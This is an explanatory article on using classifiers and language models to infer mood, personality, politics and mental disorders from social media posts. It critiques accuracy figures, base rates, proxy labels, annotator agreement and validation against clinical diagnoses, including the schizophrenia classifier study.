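# Risks of inferring psychological states from social media posts

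## How classifiers read psychological states from posts

Psychological inference means estimating a person's beliefs, mood, personality traits or mental condition from what they post online. Psychiatrists, advertisers, political campaigns and social media platforms all have uses for it. The software is usually a classifier, a program that sorts people or posts into categories such as "depressed" and "not depressed". A developer trains it on many examples that are already labeled with their categories.

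Critics worry about persuasion, diagnosis and data quality. A profile lets a sender fit a message to the temperament or fears of someone who doesn't know the profile exists, which researchers call psychological targeting. An institution can also treat a score computed from a few hundred posts as if it were a clinician's diagnosis. The score itself may be inaccurate, because the training examples often have unreliable labels and come mostly from young people who post a lot. More accurate scores would reduce false diagnoses but make covert persuasion easier.

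### Origins and aims

People looked for signs of distress in online writing before they had software to do it. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) traces the work to November 1999, when psychiatrists followed discussions on a Norwegian health forum by reading them. Ten years later, researchers searched Facebook for first-year university students whose status updates mentioned symptoms of depression, then screened those who agreed. Students who had posted about symptoms were more than twice as likely to be at risk.

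Automated inference grew quickly around 2013. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook Likes alone to predict attributes ranging from political party to intelligence. The Likes came from more than 58,000 volunteers, through an app that gave its users psychological tests. Some cues had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted. For example, liking curly fries was associated with a high intelligence score. *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier trained to estimate from a year of tweets whether a person would later report an episode of depression.

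Proponents point to a gap in care. Most forms of mental illness have no reliable laboratory test, so diagnosis depends heavily on what patients report. De Choudhury (2025) notes in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* that most Americans who meet the criteria for a mental illness get too little treatment or none. Questionnaires are infrequent and rely on memory, whereas posts are dated and accumulate in the course of ordinary life. The Microsoft group imagined an early-warning program that would alert users and point them to professional help or to friends. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Models in Mental Health* that people who cannot get care, or hesitate to seek it, write about their distress on social media.

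De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013), in *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, proposed using Twitter to track depression in whole populations, as a public health tool that would complement surveys. Errors about individuals probably matter least in this use, since nobody has to act on one person's score, but errors in the same direction across a whole group would still distort the count.

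### From posts to a score

Dana, an invented user, is 23, works night shifts in a warehouse, and posts on a public forum about her shifts, her football team and occasionally her bad sleep. She has never taken part in a study, so the pipeline that will score her begins with data from other people.

A developer needs posts from at least a few hundred people and a label for each person. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". The Microsoft group paid crowdworkers 90 cents each to fill in two standard depression questionnaires and asked for their Twitter names. Of the 1,583 who finished, 637 agreed to share their feeds. After dropping careless answers and unsuitable cases, the researchers kept 476 people and about 2.2 million tweets. They put 171 of these people in the depressed group, using a cut-off of 22 on one questionnaire, which runs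 from 0 to 60.

Those labels came from a screening test. Clinical labels, which come from a clinician's diagnosis or a medical record, are harder to get because they require recruiting patients and obtaining their consent. Many developers instead use proxy labels based on online behaviour, such as joining a depression forum or posting "I was diagnosed with depression". The "not depressed" group is often a random sample of other users, some of whom may be depressed but haven't mentioned it.

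The next step turns text into numbers. In older systems the developer chooses what to measure, and each measurement is called a feature. De Choudhury and colleagues described each person by 188 features, including posts per day, the share of replies, the frequency of words like "I", mentions of antidepressants, and an "insomnia index" that compared night-time with daytime posting. Dana's index would be high because of her job. Newer systems mostly replace hand-picked features with a neural network that converts each post into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

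Training then searches for the weighting of these numbers that best separates the labelled groups. Researchers test the weighting on people left out of training, to check that it works beyond the training data. The Microsoft group split its users into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. All the users came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the results show little about how well the classifier would work on other people, such as a warehouse worker on another platform.

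The developer then runs Dana's posts through the same conversion and gets a score, perhaps 0.71 out of 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier labels Dana "depressed". A high score means only that her posts resemble those of people who had that label in the training set, for whatever reason they were given it. Yes-or-no output like this is the norm. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviews 75 studies, and 63 of the 69 that sorted people or posts into categories used just two.

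A platform might use a classifier's result to show a user a helpline number, a campaign might use it to choose an advertisement for her, and a health department might use it to add her to a regional count. The threshold for flagging someone should depend on how the result will be used. A low threshold misses fewer people in trouble but flags more who are fine. Flagging someone by mistake does little harm if they are shown a helpline number, but a good deal if the police visit them.

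### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers report classifiers' success in several ways, including AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person who has the attribute higher than a randomly chosen person who lacks it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans and described this as correct classification in 85% of cases. Each case is a pair of people, one from each party, so the result does not mean the model would classify 85 of 100 individual users correctly.

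For quantities that come in degrees, such as extraversion, the usual measure is the correlation, r, between predicted and measured scores. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, so the best personality result from Likes, r = 0.43 for openness to experience, corresponds to about 18%. The researchers noted that when people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. The prediction looks impressive by comparison, but that low correlation partly reflects a short test, with 20 questions spread over five traits.

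Researchers also score classifiers on precision and recall. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition. The depression classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 64% for labeling everyone "not depressed." Its recall was 0.63 and its precision 0.74, so about three in four flagged users were depressed. But 36% of the people in the sample were depressed, well above the yearly North American rates that De Choudhury and colleagues cite, which are 3–5% for men and 8–10% for women.

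If the classifier keeps the same error rates among 1,000 people, 7% of whom are depressed, it correctly flags 44 of the 70 who are depressed and wrongly flags about 114 of the 930 who are not. Only about 28% of the flagged people are depressed, because people without depression far outnumber those with it. Dana, if flagged, is therefore probably not depressed.

A model can do very well on held-back data and still lack both construct validity and external validity. Construct validity means that a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Membership of a depression forum, for instance, may not indicate depression, since worried relatives join too. External validity means that a result holds for people and settings outside the data it came from. De Choudhury reports both failures in models that learned from proxy labels and then did badly on diagnosed patients.

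### A prompt in place of a training set

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made most of this pipeline optional. Developers train them on enormous amounts of general text, and they can then follow written instructions for tasks they weren't trained on, which researchers call zero-shot use. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-question personality test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the updates in batches of 20, with a short prompt that began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models returned scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers averaged.

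The prompt's results had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own test scores, compared with 0.37 for an earlier model trained specifically for the job on Facebook text. But the prompt needed no training data, and it was used with two models that are now several generations old.

Results for emotion look similar. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) ran nine freely available models on their own hardware to identify which of eight emotions linked to depression were present in a Reddit post. The best of the nine reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the best model trained on labelled posts. They then ran the best of the nine on 469,692 unlabelled Reddit posts and comments.

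Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* that this works because general text already contains the associations that a dedicated training set used to supply, such as which bands, cars or turns of phrase go with which party. A language model learns them in ordinary training, even if no one intends to build a profiler.

This changes who can do the profiling. The old method needed expensive labelled data from thousands of volunteers, each with a questionnaire and an archive of posts. Peters and Matz point out that this expense held back the spread of personality prediction among scientists and businesses. They welcome cheaper research but also warn of manipulation at scale. The expense also limited misuse. The remaining cost is a small fee per person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents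 can identify anonymous users. A model summarised a user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, then searched the web for the person's real name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same kind of model can then write a message tailored to that person.

Developers who train a classifier can hold back some of their labelled examples to measure its errors. Someone who simply prompts a language model has no labelled examples, so they get a confident score for a person's psychological state with no error rate. *Mind Reading or Misreading* (2025), a study of personality prediction, notes that this zero-shot use is common precisely where labelled data are scarce, and therefore where nobody can easily check the results.

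### How much a post can show

Psychological inference covers very different targets, and posts are better evidence for some than for others.

Beliefs are the easiest psychological states to infer, because people state them. People also reveal their political stance when they discuss other things. Lee and colleagues took about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum and had GPT-4o infer their political side from their comments in non-political forums. The F1 was 0.61 for comments from a single forum, where guessing would give 0.5. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined each user's results, keeping only those in which the model reported most confidence. But active partisans are probably easier to classify than most people, and the same method reached only 0.69 on a debating site where users had simply declared a party.

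Distorted thinking, such as the conviction that one mistake ruins everything, is also a kind of belief, but it is harder to identify. Someone who posts "I ruin everything" may be expressing a settled view of themselves or joking about a burnt dinner.

Personality traits are stable by definition, so inferring them takes many posts over a long period. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had two models rate 1,214 Italian Facebook users from their posts in each of two consecutive years. The models' combined ratings correlated between the two years at 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the trait, so the inferred profiles persisted in part but also changed a fair amount.

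Moods pass, and a post captures only one moment. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) compared three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts taken from three different forums. Between 72% and 74% of the variation in the inferred profiles was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people. The researchers take this as evidence that situation outweighs character. However, their calculation doesn't separate the effect of situation from measurement error, and their two extraction methods barely agreed on individual scales (an average correlation of 0.06), so some of the variation within each person is probably noise. Whether that variation comes from situation or noise, one post is a weak basis for a claim about what somebody is like.

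More text does not always make predictions better. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents, a far more intimate record than public posts, and had them predict the teenagers' answers to eight questionnaires. The predictions modestly tracked individual differences in things that happen in the messages themselves, namely talk about mental health (r up to 0.38), discrimination and hostile treatment by peers. For felt support, belonging, disturbed sleep and comparison with others, the correlations were near zero or negative. The models took a kind message as a sign that the recipient felt supported, but often the recipient did not.

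A post is even weaker evidence of a disorder than of an emotion. Clinicians diagnose major depression from symptoms that include changes in sleep, appetite and energy, and they ask how long the symptoms have lasted and how they have affected the person's life. A forum comment may mention none of this. Gulino and Petrucci nevertheless convert the emotions detected in a comment into a severity score, giving extra weight to hopelessness, worthlessness and suicidal intent, and label a total of 7 or more "severe depression". About 43% of the posts in Reddit's depression forum got that label. They present the system as a tool for support and triage and say that it does not replace clinical assessment. But they measured its accuracy against human labels of the emotions in posts, and no one had examined the people who wrote them.

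## Where the labels come from and how far annotators agree

Most researchers in this field never examine the people whose posts they label. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles from January 2021 to January 2026 that used machine learning to detect mental health risk in social media text. In 104 of the studies (76.5%), the labels were proxies, such as membership of an online community, keywords, hashtags or users' descriptions of themselves. In 19 (14.0%), researchers combined automatic labelling with checks by human readers. Only seven (5.1%) used questionnaires, and six (4.4%) used clinical or service records. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so the shares for the whole field may differ somewhat.

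### What each kind of label records

A forum label records where somebody posted. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) uses 54,412 Reddit posts from five forums and treats the forum's name as the condition. Four of the forums are about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicide. The fifth, Off My Chest, is for confessions of any kind, but the dataset counts it as a condition too. Researchers tend to check few of these labels. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) uses 37,821 posts from a suicide forum and other forums, including one on geopolitics. Two coders independently judged 756 of the posts, about 2%.

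Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, measured how often people who post in an online community for a disorder give explicit evidence of having it. They collected posts from communities for seven disorders on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and used a language model to search for evidence such as a mention of a diagnosis, prescribed medication or a hospital stay. Depending on the disorder, between 9% and 29% of the people posting had given such evidence, with 19% for depression. Many of the others may have the disorder without having mentioned it, but labelling people by forum does not separate them from worried parents. The share was lowest for autism, where the researchers also accepted reports by family members, so some of the people who gave evidence were probably parents.

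Keyword searches collect a wider range of posts, but Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* that they bring in too much news, advocacy and humour and miss people who describe distress in words that aren't on the list.

A self-declared diagnosis is better evidence, since the user has at least claimed to have the condition. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a widely known example, the Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset. Researchers searched for sentences such as "my doctor diagnosed me with depression", downloaded the full posting history of each person who had written one, and added a comparison group of equally active users from forums unrelated to mental health. The dataset contains 9,921 users labelled depressed and 107,316 controls.

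This label wrongly includes people who recovered years ago and people who misreport. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) cites studies in which people's own reports of a depression diagnosis agreed only modestly with the results of diagnostic interviews. The label also misses anyone who has no diagnosis or keeps it private, and those people can end up among the controls. Dana, the invented warehouse worker, could easily be counted as a control without anyone asking her how she was. If 7% of the controls were depressed, as assumed in the earlier example, the control group would contain about 7,500 depressed people, nearly as many people as there are in the "depressed" group.

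Researchers also make mistakes in finding the declarations. *WPG-MoE* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a Weibo dataset of 3,711 "depressed" users, each marked by whether they had disclosed their condition. Of the 2,277 marked as not having disclosed it, 399 (17.5%) had done so. Of the 1,434 marked as having disclosed it, 16 had no surviving post that mentioned depression, anxiety, medication or treatment. Even after these corrections, about half of the "depressed" group had made no disclosure, so their label rests on weaker signs. For *CNSocialDepress* (2025), another team had annotators judge 233 candidates from the same dataset without seeing the original labels, and some users received a different label.

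When annotators read posts, the label records what a reader takes the words to express. Song lyrics or exaggeration can mislead annotators, and they can't see what a person leaves out. Label quality also depends on what happened to the data before annotation. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traced a dataset of 3,553 Reddit posts graded for depression severity and found that all of them came from an older dataset about stress, and none from a depression community. Only 3 of the 56 "severe" posts in the paper's test set mention self-harm. One text appeared twice, once labeled "minimum" and once "severe".

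Questionnaires record how people describe themselves when asked. Shani and Stade accept well-tested ones, such as the nine-question depression form PHQ-9, as an alternative to an interview with a clinician, but they list several weaknesses. Some respondents lack insight into their own state or agree with every statement. Some depression questionnaires pick up anxiety or general distress. The PHQ-9 is a screening tool for primary care, and in specialist clinics a high score is a less reliable sign of depression. Researchers often split the scores at a threshold, so someone one point below it gets the same label as someone with no symptoms. Questionnaire labels also exclude everyone who declines to fill in the form or share an account. In the Microsoft study, most people who finished the survey declined to share an account.

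Clinical records contain professionals' conclusions about people who reached care. They leave out untreated people, who matter most for early detection, and they are scarce. In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) searched for free-text mental health datasets from outside social media and found 45 published between 2004 and 2025, mostly from clinics. They attribute the scarcity to privacy rules, restricted access and the work of annotation, and note that collecting such data can involve ethics reviews, annotator training and repeated requests for permission.

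### Circular labels

A classifier trained on proxy labels can learn to detect talk about depression instead of depression itself. Suppose every "depressed" example comes from a depression forum and every "not depressed" example from forums about cooking or football. Words like "therapist" and "meds" then separate the two groups almost perfectly, so training gives them heavy weights. The classifier also does well in testing, because the test posts come from the same forums. But it would probably flag a nursing student discussing depression while revising for an exam, and miss a depressed person who only posted about football.

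He and colleagues read high scores in this literature as evidence that a model can separate proxy groups on a particular platform, not as diagnostic accuracy. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) describes a classifier that was trained on self-declared diagnoses and reached an F1 of 0.91. Qualitative analysis of the training data showed that it contained only a narrow range of the ways people experience a diagnosis. This limitation carried over into the model, and the F1 score did not reveal it.

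*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) tested a symptom classifier trained only on sentences that expressed symptoms. The classifier scored about 0.9 on test sentences of the same kind. On ordinary tweets, it labeled sports banter as symptoms with high confidence, presumably because its training set had no symptom-free text.

Developers can reduce this circularity by removing the forum posts and disclosures and training on the person's other writing. In Jin and colleagues' data from Weibo, the share of negative-emotion words in the depression community was 2.50 percentage points higher in posts by users who had disclosed depression than among controls. On the same users' personal timelines, the gap was 1.14 points. People who disclose depression therefore seem to write differently elsewhere too, but more than half of the difference depended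 on the setting. The comparison still covers only people willing to disclose.

### Agreement beyond chance

Annotators who read posts can at least check one another. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who both label nearly everything "not depressed" will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 posts, and each marks 20 as depressed. If they marked posts at random at those rates, they would both choose "depressed" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both choose "not depressed" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It is much lower than 80% because the annotators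 agree on "not depressed" for 70 posts but on "depressed" for only 10, and each marks another 10 as depressed that the other does not. If each had marked half of the posts as depressed, the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.6.

Published kappas vary widely, in large part because annotators are asked different questions. In *ReDepress* (Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), three clinical psychologists read posts by Reddit users who had recovered from depression and judged whether each post showed rumination (going over the same troubles again and again) or a negative slant in attention, memory or interpretation. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more annotators, was 0.17 for rumination, 0.18 for memory, 0.29 for interpretation and 0.39 for attention.

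Kappa can be low because one category dominates. That may explain part of the low kappa for memory, since the final label was "no bias" for 1,828 of 2,337 posts. It doesn't explain the low kappa for rumination, where the final labels were spread more evenly over reflection, brooding and neither. Those totals imply chance agreement of about 39%, so a kappa of 0.17 means that two psychologists chose the same label for roughly half of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues also report "majority agreement" of 0.92 to 0.99 for the same four judgments. This measure seems to count a post as settled when two of the three psychologists chose the same category. With three categories, three people guessing at random would do that 78% of the time.

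The same psychologists reached an agreement of 0.76 on whether a user had relapsed, but the researchers had already done most of the sorting. They had searched for self-declared diagnoses, used two language models to find posts mentioning recovery and relapse, and checked the results by hand before sending the psychologists 208 users. The psychologists could not settle on an answer for four of them. The 0.76 therefore measures agreement about whether someone in this preselected group wrote that their depression had come back, which is much easier to judge from posts than rumination. None of the psychologists interviewed the users.

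The kappa of about 0.75 in *MATCHA* also measures agreement only on whether a post contained explicit evidence of a diagnosis or treatment. Three researchers judged 200 posts, without trying to diagnose anyone, and their raw agreement was 87.3%. The language model had accepted half of the posts, which made the sample unusually balanced and kept chance agreement low. If only 10% of the posts had been positive, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.29, although people would probably agree more often on a sample full of obviously irrelevant posts. On the harder task of marking 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event, a larger team of trained annotators reached 0.72, averaged over the categories.

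Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025), in *ReDSM5*, report no kappa because a single licensed psychologist reviewed all 1,484 posts. The psychologist looked for the nine depression symptoms in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and wrote a reason for each decision, which lets others inspect the judgments. Three other experts had already labelled sentences from these posts using a different list of 21 symptoms. In 392 of the posts they had flagged, the psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom, though some of that gap comes from the stricter DSM-5 list rather than from disagreement. The researchers' best model matched the psychologist's labels with an F1 of 0.54, but without a second annotator we can't tell whether that is poor or close to what another psychologist would have achieved.

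Relying on one expert causes a further problem in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in posts. One psychiatrist wrote the severity scale, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the clinical instructions for the language model under test. Two colleagues from his department rated posts as a check on reliability. The model may agree with the labels partly because it follows his instructions. Labelling can be much more reliable with a published scale and trained raters. For *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors used the official guidelines to grade 1,200 posts for suicidal thinking, and their kappa was 0.82.

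### How well psychiatrists agree

It would be unfair to expect annotators to agree more than psychiatrists do. Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which clinicians separately interviewed and diagnosed the same patients. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists the kappas, which include 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Agreement was higher for some other conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder at 0.67. Seemüller, in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the new manual, called the depression result very disappointing.

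The words used to describe kappa values have also changed. According to Boberg and colleagues, leading researchers in the 1970s counted only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory. In the DSM-5 trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good". An annotation team that reports "good" agreement may be using either scale.

Boberg and colleagues then ran their own test, which is closer to what annotators do. They gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries, and each doctor chose from 30 diagnoses. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, and two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees.

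| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Three clinical psychologists | Thinking patterns in a post | 0.17 to 0.39 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same psychologists | Relapse in preselected users | 0.76 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three researchers | Explicit evidence of diagnosis or treatment in a post | 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues | One psychologist | Nine depression symptoms in a post | None reported |
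| Li and colleagues | Two computer science students | The form that evidence of depression takes in a user's posts | 0.71 |
| DSM-5 field trials, in Boberg and colleagues | Clinicians interviewing patients | Depression | 0.28 |
| Boberg and colleagues | 1,038 doctors | Diagnosis from a written case | 0.48 (alpha) |

The computer science students reading Weibo and Reddit posts agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did, but this doesn't mean they were better at judging depression. The students took people already labelled "depressed" and sorted them by the kind of evidence in their posts, and both students read the same text. In the field trials, each clinician interviewed the patient separately, so the kappa was lower if the patient told them different things or the patient's mood had changed. It is also harder to decide whether a person is ill than whether a sentence mentions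 a prescription.

Better procedure does seem to help clinicians agree. In *Navigating young minds*, a study of the Greek version of a standard diagnostic interview for young people, agreement between raters was 0.84 for major depression and 0.73 for generalised anxiety, though on only 18 and 9 interviews. Boberg's doctors also did well on clear cases, with 88% giving the expected diagnosis for the depression case. The researchers had chosen cases to meet the diagnostic criteria, whereas people don't write posts with the criteria in mind.

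A clinical label based on one routine diagnosis is therefore itself noisy, and a classifier that sometimes disagrees with it may not be wrong. Shani and Stade recommend structured interviews for this reason, and remind computer scientists that a measure can't be more valid than it is reliable. The noise in clinical labels doesn't make forum labels an adequate substitute. Two psychiatrists who disagree about a patient are both judging whether the patient is depressed, while a forum's name shows only where someone posted, however consistently people interpret it.

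### Beliefs and distorted thinking

Proxy labels work better for political beliefs, because what people declare about their own politics is close to what is being measured. Lee and colleagues labeled users by forum, which would mislabel people who join a partisan forum to argue with its members, but they kept only popular users, who are unlikely to be opponents.

Distorted thinking is much harder to label. Therapists sort it into types such as overgeneralisation (drawing a sweeping conclusion from one event) and labelling (reducing a person to a single bad word). Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, found that a public dataset contains the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" twice, once under each of these types. Both labels seem defensible. If one copy falls in the training data and the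 other in the test data, a classifier that gives the label it learned will be marked wrong.

Classifiers are much better at detecting whether a text contains any distortion than at naming the type. Kolonin and Arinicheva report that earlier researchers, working with text from real exchanges between therapists and clients, reached an F1 of 0.79 for detection but 0.30 for naming the type. On a dataset of artificial examples, another team reached 0.95 for detection. Text composed to illustrate a distortion is probably much clearer than what people write in distress. Annotators also face a problem that training would not solve. A thought is distorted if it misrepresents the facts, and an annotator who reads "I'm bad at my job" doesn't know whether that is true.

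### Labels written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to label posts, which can label a million in the time a psychologist takes to label a few hundred. Chhetri and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, label Bluesky posts for whether the writers expressed suicidal thoughts of their own and, separately, for whether they expressed their own mental distress more broadly. Two people with computing backgrounds and no clinical training then independently labelled a sample, settled their disagreements, and compared the agreed labels with the model's.

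On suicidal thoughts, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, and the model had a kappa of 0.64 with their agreed labels. Nearly all the posts the model flagged were correct, but it missed 29 of the 65 that the annotators had marked as suicidal. It overcounted distress, marking 60.8% of the sample as positive, against 17.2% after human review, because it included metaphors, campaigning and remarks about other people. The annotators also agreed less with each other on distress, with a kappa of 0.60, but the model's kappa with the human labels was only 0.22. If its error rate was the same across the full dataset, only about 1,300 of the 4,793 posts labelled as distress actually expressed distress.

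Chhetri and colleagues note that classifiers trained on these labels are scored on their agreement with Llama. This is the same circularity as with forum-based labels, except that the labels come from a language model. A classifier can reach a high F1 by reproducing Llama's errors, such as labeling awareness campaigns as personal disclosures.

Checks on other projects look more reassuring. Li and colleagues used a larger model to score more than 900,000 posts for signs such as symptoms and mentions of treatment. Its F1 against human labels was above 0.80 on the main yes-or-no questions. Jin and colleagues' model had a precision of 88% and a recall of 83% in their audit. That recall may be too high for the whole collection, because the audit contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. People judged that the model should have accepted 18 of the 100 rejected posts. If those 100 were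 typical, and the model rejected nine posts for each one it accepted, its recall over the whole collection would be about 35%.

Checking a model's output with another model gives only limited evidence that the output is correct. In the Twitter study where a classifier found symptoms in sports banter, the researchers used language models both to produce the labels for tuning and to filter out irrelevant tweets, and they warn that the two may share blind spots. A human annotator and the language model initially agreed only fairly well on the labels. One person then settled the disagreements, so the corrected labels depend heavily on that person's reading.

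### The case for proxy labels

The first argument for proxies is that they allow larger datasets. The Reddit diagnosis dataset covers more than 117,000 people, while ReDepress required three psychologists and covers 204 people. Several of the interview datasets that Puspo and colleagues list have fewer than 200 entries, which is very few for training a model to recognise something people express in so many ways. Shani and Stade, who are critical of proxies, accept that clinical assessment at the scale machine learning needs may be unaffordable.

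Proxies also place less burden on patients, who don't have to sit through an interview or release their medical notes. However, researchers usually collect posts without the consent of the people who wrote them. Proxies can include people who can't get care or hesitate to seek it, whom clinical records leave out.

How far this defence holds depends on what the classifier is for. A moderator who wants to find posts about suicide needs a label for the text, and trained readers can supply a good one. A forum label may do for a rough first pass. A claim about whether the author has a disorder needs a label for the person. A larger sample doesn't make up for the wrong kind of label, because it averages out random errors but not systematic ones. People who announce a diagnosis differ systematically from those who keep quiet, and collecting more of them doesn't remove that difference.

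Shani and Stade propose that researchers use a measure one step better than the one they had planned. Someone planning to write a single question about mood could instead use one that others have tested. Someone who needs a proxy could combine several, or get clinical assessments for a small part of the sample and check how well the proxy matches them. At the least, they want researchers to state that a depression label taken from Twitter is not a diagnosis.

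## Predictions checked against diagnoses and questionnaires

To check a classifier properly, researchers need posts and an independent assessment from the same people, and few teams have both. Where researchers have made the comparison, accuracy has usually been well below that on proxy-labelled test sets, though seldom zero.

### Schizophrenia classifiers tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, ran the first direct test of proxy labels. They trained three schizophrenia classifiers on Twitter data, each using a different common proxy for a diagnosis. The "follower" classifier used data from 861 people who followed a schizophrenia support organisation. The "declaration" classifier used data from 412 people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis. For the "vetted" classifier, two psychiatrists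 read the declarations of 635 people, along with the ten tweets before and after each one, and the researchers kept the 153 people whose declarations the psychiatrists judged genuine. Each group had a matched comparison group of other Twitter users.

The team also recruited 88 patients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia confirmed by structured interview, and 55 healthy volunteers. All provided their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a "patient" classifier on 80% of this group and tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

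| Classifier | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 held-back people | Patients recognised (of 20) | Volunteers cleared (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| Declaration | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 2 |
| Vetted | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 1 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 8 |

The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst when tested on patients and healthy volunteers. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually gave healthy volunteers higher schizophrenia scores than patients. The psychiatrists' vetting helped, but the vetted classifier still labelled eight of the nine healthy people as having schizophrenia. Labelling all 29 people as patients would have been correct for 20 of them, more than any of the three proxy classifiers labelled correctly.

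The researchers then looked at the words behind the mistakes. The follower classifier gave heavy weight to "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", so it flagged a healthy volunteer who had posted "are you bad for my mental health". It also treated swearing as a sign of health, so it classified a patient who swore a lot as healthy. It probably learned this because people who follow a support charity include carers and professionals who tweet politely. The vetted classifier missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy classifiers had learned how people write when they are open about schizophrenia and looking for support. Most of the patients had private accounts and did not write that way.

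The test has serious limits, including its small size. With 20 patients and 9 volunteers, a classifier that scored people at random would get an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of such tests. The declaration and vetted classifiers are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while the follower classifier probably did worse than guessing and the patient classifier probably did better.

The platforms also differed, since the proxy classifiers learned from Twitter and 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The researchers compared the language on the two sites, using numerical representations of the words, and found similarities of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 is identical. Those scores are weak evidence that the change of site didn't matter, because a similar measure gave 0.91 between the followers' tweets and the patients' posts, and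 the follower classifier still failed on those patients. Some of the drop may come from the change of site rather than the labels.

The patient classifier, by contrast, had the advantage of being tested on people recruited in the same way as those it had learned from. It may also have learned to recognize Facebook text, which was a weak clue to illness because 83% of the patients gave Facebook data, compared with 58% of the volunteers. The experiment shows that a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.95 on proxy data and still fail on patients, but it can't show how much of the failure the labels caused.

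### Tweets and questionnaire scores

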